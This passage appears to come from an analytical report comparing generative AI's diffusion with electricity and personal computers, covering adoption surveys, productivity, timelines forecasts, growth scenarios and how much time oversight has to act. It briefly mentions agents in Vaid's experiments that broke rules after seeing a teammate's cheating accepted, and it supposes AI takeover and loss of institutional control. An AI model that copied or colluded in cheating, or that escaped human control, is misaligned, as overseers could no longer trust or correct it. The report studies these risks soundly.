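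Estimates of which jobs AI could affect, such as those in *GPTs are GPTs*, predict some of this pattern but miss a lot. One such measure implies that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8 per cent do, probably because their records are confidential and errors could do harm. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49 per cent use it, about twice the predicted share. Bick and colleagues also find that people who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks. If experience is the cause, recent adopters will use AI for more tasks as they learn, even if AI stops improving.

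Executives are light users too. More than two-thirds of those Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, but average use is 1.5 hours a week.

### Jobs and productivity

Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists who found rapid adoption but light use in most firms, completed most of their analysis in June 2026. They describe AI's effects on employment as small and somewhat mixed, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years. They think this mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, but they expect large and lasting productivity gains from AI later. The clearest effects so far come from building AI. Data centres have pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise headline inflation.

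Businesses also report little effect on employment. Tabarrok quotes a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7 per cent of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment over six months, 2.3 per cent reported an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. But most of the firms weren't using AI. If only the 18 per cent that used it reported changes, about a quarter of users saw one. Nearly as many firms reported decreases as increases, but the survey counts firms rather than jobs, and one large employer can cut more jobs than a hundred small ones add.

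Esposito and Zhang cite a tracker by the data company Revelio Labs, which shows that by August 2026 employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 20 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Their own analysis of payrolls runs only to March 2026 and finds no greater job losses in the industries most exposed to language models. In their model, a sudden 50 per cent gain in AI's efficiency would immediately cut paid hours by 4.6 per cent, which the payroll data rule out. The same gain spread over seven years would cut them by at most about a quarter of one per cent, which is too little to distinguish from no effect in the data.

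AI's effect on productivity is harder to measure. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that AI saved 1.4 per cent of working hours in late 2024. The saving has grown by about 0.8 percentage points in a year and a half. If workers turned all of that time into extra output, AI would be adding roughly half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. But they may instead finish early or take more care, and the figures rely on workers' own estimates of the time they saved.

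National figures show little sign of such a gain. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) notes that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. After the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusted for how hard people and machines were working, growth over the year was only 0.2 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent during the computer boom.

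Frey blames what he calls a verification tax. Unlike a spreadsheet, AI can make plausible mistakes, so someone with the relevant expertise has to check its work. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff, whose mistakes are easy to spot, by about 14 per cent. In a trial using early-2025 tools, experienced programmers working on their own projects were 19 per cent slower with AI, but coding agents have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about programming now. The argument remains stronger for law or medicine, where no quick test exposes an error. Another possible explanation is that firms are still in the dip of the productivity J-curve.

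### The same stage in three technologies

Esposito and Zhang date each technology from what they call its first usable product. For electricity this is the transmission line from Niagara Falls in 1896, for computing the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, and for AI the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The table combines their dates with the historical figures on business equipment and productivity given earlier.

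| Measure | Electricity | Personal computer | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at work | No comparable survey | 25% of workers after 7 years | 45% of workers after 7 years |
| People at home | About 40% of homes after 26 years | About 40% of homes after 22 years | 39–45% of adults after 5 to 6 years |
| Firms | No comparable survey | No comparable survey | 25% of businesses after nearly 8 years |
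| Intensity of use | 10% of factory power after 8 years | 5% of the services of business equipment after 8 years | 6% of working hours after 7 years |
| Measured productivity | Surge in manufacturing after 23 years | Growth picks up after 18 years | Little visible effect after 7 years |

AI is far ahead of the older technologies in number of users but has no clear lead in intensity of use, although the units differ too much for a ranking. Esposito and Zhang compare the share of firms that use AI with the share of factory power that came from electric motors. This favours AI because a firm where one person consulted a chatbot counts as a full adopter, while a factory with one small motor added only that motor's horsepower. It is too early to tell how AI will affect productivity, since neither of the older technologies had shown much effect after seven years either.

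Esposito and Zhang also measure the time from breakthrough to first usable product, and find that it shrank from 14 years for electricity to six for both computing and AI. This result depends heavily on the dates they chose. They date electricity's breakthrough to 1879–1882, the years of Edison's lamp and his Pearl Street power station. But Pearl Street already had paying customers, and electricity was driving machinery in American factories by about 1883. If that factory use counts as the first product, it came only about four years after the lamp.

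For computing, Esposito and Zhang start from the microprocessor in 1971, although large computers were in use by 1952, 25 years before the first mass-market personal computers. For AI, they start from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and stop at GPT-2, which few people could put to practical use. Stopping at ChatGPT in November 2022 gives a lag of ten years. With these alternative dates, the lags are four years for electricity, 25 for computing and ten for AI, so they no longer shorten steadily. Esposito and Zhang work for micro1, an AI company that has an interest in AI appearing to spread quickly.

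AI's lead over the personal computer among workers is much more robust, because AI is well ahead whichever milestones are used as starting points. A quarter of American workers used a computer in 1984, 13 years after the microprocessor, seven after the first mass-market machines and three after the IBM PC. In spring 2026, 45 per cent said they used generative AI, about thirteen and a half years after AlexNet, seven after GPT-2 and three and a half after ChatGPT.

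### Does cheap access make the comparison unfair?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A personal computer was expensive, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, so first use of AI is a much smaller commitment. They also object that a count of users doesn't measure how many hours people spend with each technology.

One could reply that low cost is a real reason technologies spread quickly, so correcting for it would remove part of what the comparison is meant to measure. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* points out a different mismatch: older figures often count households, while AI figures count individuals. This can make AI's spread look slower by comparison, because a household with one computer counts as an adopter even if only one person uses it.

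Cheap access is what matters for how soon people can get hold of a capability, whether to write a report or to plan a fraud. The objection is stronger when the question is how soon firms will reorganise. An employer that bought a computer in 1984 had already decided to change something about the work, whereas an employee who opens a free chatbot hasn't made that decision for the firm.

AI's price is also falling far faster than the computer's did. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI's price would fall 10,000-fold in under four years, a drop that took computers four decades. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and finds that the most advanced models have become more expensive to run.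 A firm that always uses the best model may therefore never see its costs fall.

Even a steep fall in the price of AI saves users little if most of their costs are for other things. Suppose a firm pays $200 a year for each worker's AI and $2,000 for training that worker and checking the results. A 13-fold cut in the price of the AI would save about $185, or 8 per cent of the total. Similarly, factory owners who bought electric motors to save coal spent most of their money on other things.

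Price matters more for agents, which can use a lot of computing power on one job while taking little of anyone's time. The survey measure of intensity could miss growth in their use because it counts people's working hours and leaves out the time an agent runs unattended.

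## What does the historical record imply for AI timelines?

AI already has many users but little visible effect on national productivity, so a forecast of when it will "arrive" is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies the event. The event could be a capability first existing, AI companies using it in their own research, most firms using it, or its effects appearing in national statistics. These events may be decades apart, so forecasts of 2027 and 2050 can be compatible if they refer to different events.

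| Event | Position in late 2026 | Closest historical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A capability exists | Agents finish many day-long software tasks but do poor open-ended research | None, because a diffusion lag starts only once the technology works |
| AI companies use it in their own research | They already do | Thin: a few makers that used their own products early |
| Most firms use it | About a quarter of American businesses use AI, mostly lightly | 36 years from the first electric drive in a factory until motors supplied most factory power |
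| It shows in national statistics | Little visible effect on productivity | 36 years for electricity in factories, 43 for large computers |

Past delays are evidence of how long most firms take to use a new technology and how long its effects take to appear in national statistics, but they can't be used to predict when a capability will first exist. Someone in 1850 who knew that factories would take 36 years to benefit from electric motors could not have worked out from this when anybody would invent a good motor. Hanson's comparison with electricity is therefore compatible with an AI system being able to do a scientist's job next year and few firms making full use of it for decades.

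Diffusion can still affect capability indirectly. Sales help pay for the next model, as in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account of chips, and AI systems may learn some skills only from real-world use.

The historical record is less informative about how soon AI companies will use their own products. General Electric electrified its own plant when most factories still used steam, so a company can adopt its own technology early. But electric lighting did little to help engineers design better dynamos. Computers are a better comparison because engineers have long used them to design better chips. That feedback loop produced decades of rapid improvement, with people doing the research throughout.

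### Speed limits on invention, application and diffusion

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI progress has a separate speed limit at each of three stages: inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and getting those products into wide use.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence on diffusion from about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, for example to assess criminal risk, price insurance or flag possible child maltreatment. Most of these systems still rely on regression, a decades-old statistical technique. Almost none use modern methods, largely because complex models are hard to check and mistakes can be harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to stay slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

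On developing applications, "AI as Normal Technology" compares two systems that learned from their own experience. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in more conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe. Many organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry or even each firm. And some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, which societies won't let developers speed up at will.

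Of the limits they describe, Narayanan and Kapoor are least committed to the one on invention. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might relieve this problem by doing AI research itself, but they write that their case for slow economic effects is "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

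Narayanan (2026) was more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. Narayanan said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that effects would be slow however fast the methods improved, because that claim would also apply to recursive self-improvement. The two statements are consistent only if a discontinuity could also change the later stages, for example by producing systems that remove the obstacles to their own use.

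Narayanan still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and repeat that human and organisational change will set the pace. But they don't treat these limits as fixed. For example, if AI finds promising drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, they want to know whether trials could safely be quicker.

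### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine the pace. A hospital board may spend years choosing a tool to predict sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institution. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Adoption figures like these don't measure intensity of use, but the group argues that hours of use are a poor guide to importance, because an official could take a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

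A small calculation shows how far the first adopter can run ahead of the typical one. Suppose 1,000 organisations each wait a random time before adopting a technology. The waits are independent and follow an exponential distribution with an average of 20 years. The chance that a given organisation is still waiting after t years is

P(still waiting) = e^(−t/20).

This falls to one half when t = 20 × ln 2, so the median organisation waits about 14 years. The chance that all 1,000 are still waiting is e^(−1000t/20), or e^(−50t). The first adopter therefore waits a fiftieth of a year on average, or about a week.

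The one-week figure depends heavily on assuming an exponential distribution. Under that assumption, an organisation that hasn't yet adopted is as likely to do so in the first week as in any later week, as if adoption took no preparation. If instead the likelihood of adopting soon rises with the square of the time elapsed, as suppliers appear and managers learn, the first organisation waits about two years. The typical organisation waits nearly 20 years, and the average is still 20.

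The example also depends on the organisations' delays being independent. Small factories could not electrify until utilities sold them power, and if all 1,000 organisations must wait five years for something similar, none will adopt in the first week. The example treats adoption as a single event, but a firm can buy a motor and rearrange its factory twenty years later.

Fewer than 1,000 companies can build the most capable AI. If there were five, with the same exponentially distributed waits, the first would adopt it after four years on average. So the case for fast adoption inside AI companies depends on their expertise, light regulation, and not having to buy the system from anyone.

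The case is weaker for governments and armed forces, the other adopters that the AI Futures Project considers decisive. The project cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million of American defence contracts with four AI companies. Neither figure shows that an agency or an army has reorganised around AI. Navies took decades to reorganise around electricity, though small units such as codebreakers were quicker. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their speed limits don't settle how quickly armed forces will adopt it.

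The fastest adopter matters more for some harms than for others. One reckless company could be enough to cause an AI takeover, but wages across a country depend on what the typical employer does.

### Can agents do the adapting?

The best reason to expect AI to break the historical pattern is that a capable agent might do much of the work of reorganizing the firms that adopt it, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. The AI Futures Project points out that AI is already unusually easy to fit into existing work, because a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. More capable systems could also write the software that connects them to a firm's records, plan new procedures and train the staff, which would supply part of the complementary investment that took so long in the past.

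The group also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars took two decades because current AI systems learn inefficiently from data. This is a good reply about driving but a less convincing one about medicine, where an efficient learner might need fewer patients in a trial but would still have to wait five years to find out what a drug does after five years.

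How much time agents save depends on what they can't speed up. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to reorganise: four for planning, software and training, and six for building work, official approval and the replacement of staff who leave. If agents made the first part ten times faster, the reorganisation would still take 6.4 years. Saving much more time would require shortening the other six years. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to do this too, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, but that assumes far more capable AI and officials who cooperate.

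More intelligence would not have prevented some past delays in adopting new technology. For example, a factory owner who had already paid for a plant with line shafts was often right to keep it. AI agents could shorten this kind of delay mainly by making it cheaper to start new firms.

### Automated research as a way round diffusion

If AI could do AI research, a single company might make a lot of progress without any customers reorganising. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote a version of this argument in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*. In this version, robotics may take longer, and law or regulation may slow AI's spread through medicine. But once models can automate AI research, "that's enough", because the automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems.

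Whether this happens depends on a feedback loop described in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026). More capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. The loop has to be strong enough to speed up even when the company gets no additional computing power.

Suppose AI's research ability next doubles in 12 months. If each later doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 30 per cent longer, because the easy discoveries run out, ten doublings take about 43 years. AI is improving itself in both cases, so evidence that AI speeds up research does not show that an explosion will follow.

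There is now some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Davidson takes this as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed, and as moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. A doubling of speed rules out the view that scarce computing power would stop extra research labour from helping much. Computing power could still run short later, because companies need it for experiments as well as for the AI researchers, and some improvements may appear only in very large training runs.

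In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer doubts that AI caused the speed-up. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit later. If coding agents had then doubled the pace again, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, and they aren't.

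This seriously challenges METR's 80 per cent, which is a guess about causes and much harder to check than the speed itself. Even on METR's figures, the speed-up is inside one company. A hospital would still have to reorganise its work to use a better model, so automated research completely avoids the need for diffusion only in arguments that don't depend on diffusion, such as the one about takeover.

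### A sudden fall in prediction error

OpenAI's training records contain another sign of acceleration. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and developers measure its errors as "loss". On a related measure, perplexity, a model that scores 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations.

OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models, all tested on the same text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity rose from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent.

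*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the steep fall. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the fall should end once the company has used up this backlog of research, whereas it should continue if AI is speeding up the research itself. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

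It is also unclear how much the fall means for what models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve and notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

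### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project made their forecasts much earlier on 10 November because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 per cent chance before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

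The group had already shortened its forecasts in the spring. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in the time horizons that METR measures. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, lowered his estimate of the horizon such a system would need from three years to one.

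By August the group preferred a different method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, subtract 1, and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the remainder doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. The forecast depends on the level of speed-up that counts as full automation, which nobody has observed.

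The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timelines in the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, but it is weaker evidence about how AI will do in open-ended research, where no computer can check the answer.

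The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and the others differ partly because they are forecasting different events, since an AI company could automate its research long before anyone had automated nursing or construction. But Erdil's 20 per cent and the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 per cent concern similar capabilities at similar dates, so those estimates reflect a real disagreement.

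A lag from the history of electricity can't settle AI timelines, because these are mostly forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The condition about a deliberate slowdown may matter more. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) collects reports that in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model over safety and self-improvement concerns, and OpenAI called for slower development without giving specifics.

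### How fast could the economy grow?

Forecasts of economic growth depend on diffusion, and they vary widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projects growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about half a per cent in total over a decade, according to notes on a talk by the economist Nick Bloom (Princeton, 2026).

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that shows what a forecaster has to assume to get such different results. The paper was written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and gives no probabilities for its three scenarios for the United States.

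| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
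| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The gain in overall efficiency depends on the product of AI's reach, its diffusion and the productivity gain (measured in logarithms). In the extreme scenario, this product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. With the same powerful AI but the mid-2026 level of diffusion, 10 per cent, it would be 0.04. That is less than the 0.054 in the substantial scenario, where AI is much weaker but firms use more of it.

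The historical record is therefore a direct check on these scenarios. In the extreme scenario, diffusion rises from 10 to 60 per cent in three and a half years, whereas electric motors took about 20 years to go from under 5 per cent of factory power to 53 per cent. Korinek and colleagues explain that they did not assume even faster adoption because diffusion was slow in the past. They cite Comin and Hobijn's study, among other works, but its 45-year average is for a technology's arrival in a country, not its use by firms there.

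In recent surveys, the AI-assisted share of American working hours rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent in about a year and a half. Using a stricter measure, Korinek and colleagues estimate the share of all work done with AI at 1.4 per cent in mid-2026. If that share grew at the same rate as the AI-assisted share of hours, it would reach about 3.8 per cent by 2030, almost exactly the figure in the modest scenario. The larger scenarios require AI use to spread faster, which agents could bring about.

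In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that it probably won't. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth of 4 to 5 per cent seems to them a much more reasonable baseline, and even that would be massive. They recommend thinking first about how rich a country will be and only then about its growth rate. For example, an economy needs to grow by 4.7 per cent a year to double in 15 years. At 16.6 per cent a year, it would become ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

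They argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- Firms automate quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, and not mainly on those that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

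Like Carlsmith's six premises, a list of conditions like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is, because one cause may satisfy several of them. For example, AI that could automate research might also help firms automate everything else. The last condition also isn't strictly necessary, at least for a year or two. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 per cent even though faster research adds less than 1 per cent to the stock of ideas. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model can't produce a research-driven explosion.

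The second condition reflects what economists call weak links, the slow tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. Suppose AI did half of the work behind everything people buy, instantly and for free, and all the workers moved to the other half. Output could then at most double. If the change took 15 years, it would add about 4.7 percentage points to annual growth. If it took five, it would add almost 15. Weak links therefore limit the total gain in output, but growth could still reach double digits for a time if AI spread quickly enough.

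Economists disagree about how much weak links limit growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by only 4 per cent by 2040. Epoch AI built a model called GATE to study the same question, and its researchers were surprised by how little the bottlenecks slowed growth. Conversable Economist (2026) reports that Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. This is consistent with his role as one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, where he modelled an extreme case without calling it likely.

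The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Moll and Imas's baseline growth rate is only slightly below that of the substantial scenario, though they are looking beyond 2030. They have bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15 per cent or more in any year through 2033. Growth on the extreme path could lose them the bet, but if growth peaked at 12 per cent, they would win it even though their main claim had been refuted.

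In *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Axios, 2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities, diffusion and productivity are rising. But the model's scenarios barely differ before 2028, and economists already disagree about what the productivity figures mean. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade. He told Fortune (2026) that the country was entering a "harvest phase", but cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm the trend. Carollo and colleagues, by contrast, think most of the improvement predates generative AI.

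National accounts can also overstate AI's contribution in some ways and understate it in others. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that statisticians count data centre construction as soon as companies pay for it, which can make AI's contribution look large before other firms have gained anything. But companies often record the cost of training models and preparing data as everyday expenses, which adds to the unmeasured investment behind the J-curve.

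## How much time does slow diffusion give oversight to act?

Slow diffusion gives people more time to deal with a harm only if the harm depends on diffusion. The available time is the oversight window, which runs from the first usable warning of a harm to the point after which nobody can prevent or reverse it. Oversight succeeds if

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the response < oversight window.

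"Notice" here means that someone with the authority to act learns of the warning, possibly long after an engineer or a nurse first saw it. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Route to harm, and who responds | Window | Notice | Decide | Carry out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide economic use; a government | 15 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 3 years to spare |
| Misuse of a widely available model; hospitals | 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months | 4 months too late |
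| Internal deployment; the company itself | 6 weeks | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week | 3 weeks to spare |
| Internal deployment; an outside regulator | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks too late |

For misuse, oversight has from when testers find that a restricted model can carry out an attack until attackers can get a model that is just as good. Slow diffusion doesn't lengthen this period, because attackers don't have to reorganise anything first, but it does slow hospitals' response.

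AI companies are usually the first to use their own systems, so the window for oversight to act can open and close before a system has any customers. In the table, the company has time to act, but the regulator first hears of the problem two weeks after the window has closed, and the public has still had no warning.

When a harm grows along with use, the length of the window depends on how fast use grows:

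window = d × log₂(H/h),

where d is the time in which the harm doubles, h is the level at which people notice it, and H is the level beyond which they can't undo it. Suppose a government could no longer take back control once AI made 40 per cent of its decisions, and that it noticed the problem at 5 per cent. That leaves three doublings, or 15 years if AI's share doubles every five years and three years if it doubles every year. Monitoring that caught the problem at 2.5 per cent would add one more doubling, which is five years in the slow case but only one in the fast case.

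The surveys described earlier are not yet enough to distinguish these cases. The AI-assisted share of American working hours was most recently 6.3 per cent. It will reach 20 per cent in about nine years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, or in about four if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. Ordinary lawmaking could therefore be too slow even for harms that depend on diffusion.

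### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes oversight hard even when there is a long time to act. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms have invested in the technology and other things depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

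The AI Act illustrates the first half of the dilemma. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, which were still under way when ChatGPT was released.

Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. For example, a hospital can switch off a faulty AI system in an afternoon if it pays every year to keep enough staff who can work without it.

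*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws a different lesson from the same history. It argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting rules were "brittle" and protected established firms. It recommends relying instead on the common law, the general principles that judges apply to new cases. A late response would also be ordinary on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. As Thompson summarises that view, American meatpacking and coal mining went through "an early period of safety chaos" before regulation caught up, but he concludes that AI is not normal in this sense.

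Waiting for courts and regulators to catch up is reasonable when society can survive the harm done in the meantime and the victims can get compensation. It works for a faulty hiring tool, because the victims can sue and the maker can change the tool. It can't work for a harm that leaves nobody able to bring a case, and it works badly for a gradual loss of influence that injures no one in particular.

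The dilemma is different while a new system is still inside an AI company. The company could change or stop the system at any time, because no customers depend on it yet. But outsiders may know little about the system even after its builders understand how it behaves, because it is secret rather than because it is new. Disclosure can fix this kind of ignorance, but it could not have helped people in 1900 foresee what cars would do to cities, because nobody knew yet.

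### Fire insurers and the electrical code

Electricity shows how people can use the time that slow diffusion gives them. Electric lighting started fires, and by 1882 fire insurers in New York had written rules for wiring. That year, a committee of London's Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians published its own rules. In 1893 insurers sent William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. In 1894 he opened a testing laboratory in Chicago, which became Underwriters Laboratories. By 1896 Americans were using five different electrical codes, so insurers, engineers and manufacturers met to combine them, and the first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897.

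When the code came, about 14 years after electricity first drove machinery in American factories, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for those machines. Another 25 years or so passed before 40 per cent of American homes had electricity. Most buildings therefore got their first wiring after the code existed, in large part because diffusion was slow.

Insurers also had a strong incentive, because they paid for the fires, and unusually good information, because they could compare claims from thousands of buildings. They could refuse to insure an owner who ignored the rules. The electrical companies were less reliable judges. The think tank CEPA describes how rivals staged stunts and demonstrations to show that one system was safer than the other.

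Electrical hazards sometimes persisted for years after a rule was passed to remove them. A New York law of 1884 ordered companies to bury their overhead wires in large cities, but many were still up in October 1889, when a lineman was electrocuted on them in front of a crowd. His death helped push the city to start cutting them down. Safety improvements also reached old buildings slowly. In 1975, the American electrical code first required bathroom outlets to have ground-fault interrupters, which cut the power before a shock can kill. The requirement generally applied only to new wiring, so millions of older houses went without them.

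Merrill's method suits some AI products better than others. A cable that passes a laboratory test will behave much the same way in a house, but the agents in Vaid's experiments followed the rules when they worked alone and broke them after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. A laboratory test of each agent alone would have misled the buyer. Insurers also act on claims, and no one files a claim when a society slowly loses control of its institutions.

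### A head start for defenders

The time between the first model that can carry out an attack and the wide availability of such models is useful if defenders use it to prepare. In their 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They want AI-assisted searches for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for reporting flaws beyond those in technology companies' products. To guard against biological attacks, they recommend tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that governments can find and close gaps.

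The value of a few months' head start depends on how quickly each defender can act. If a software company fixes half of its remaining flaws every month, a four-month head start will leave it with only about 6 per cent of its original flaws when attackers get the model. A hospital that takes a year to fix half of its flaws will still have 79 per cent. Early access is therefore most valuable to the people who maintain widely used software, because one repair by them can protect thousands of slower organisations.

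Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with supporters of nonproliferation about whether governments should rely on keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. They say that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive but could be enforced because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the core techniques are well known. To keep a capability restricted for more than a few months, a government would have to license models and limit both open-weight releases, which anyone can download, and paid online access. If a breakthrough then made training cheap, a society that had relied on these restrictions would have no other defence ready.

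They also object on grounds of liberty. Restrictions on releases act against harms that haven't happened yet and burden companies instead of the people who would commit the crimes. Governments have overreached in this way before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. American officials also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, though encryption later made online banking possible.

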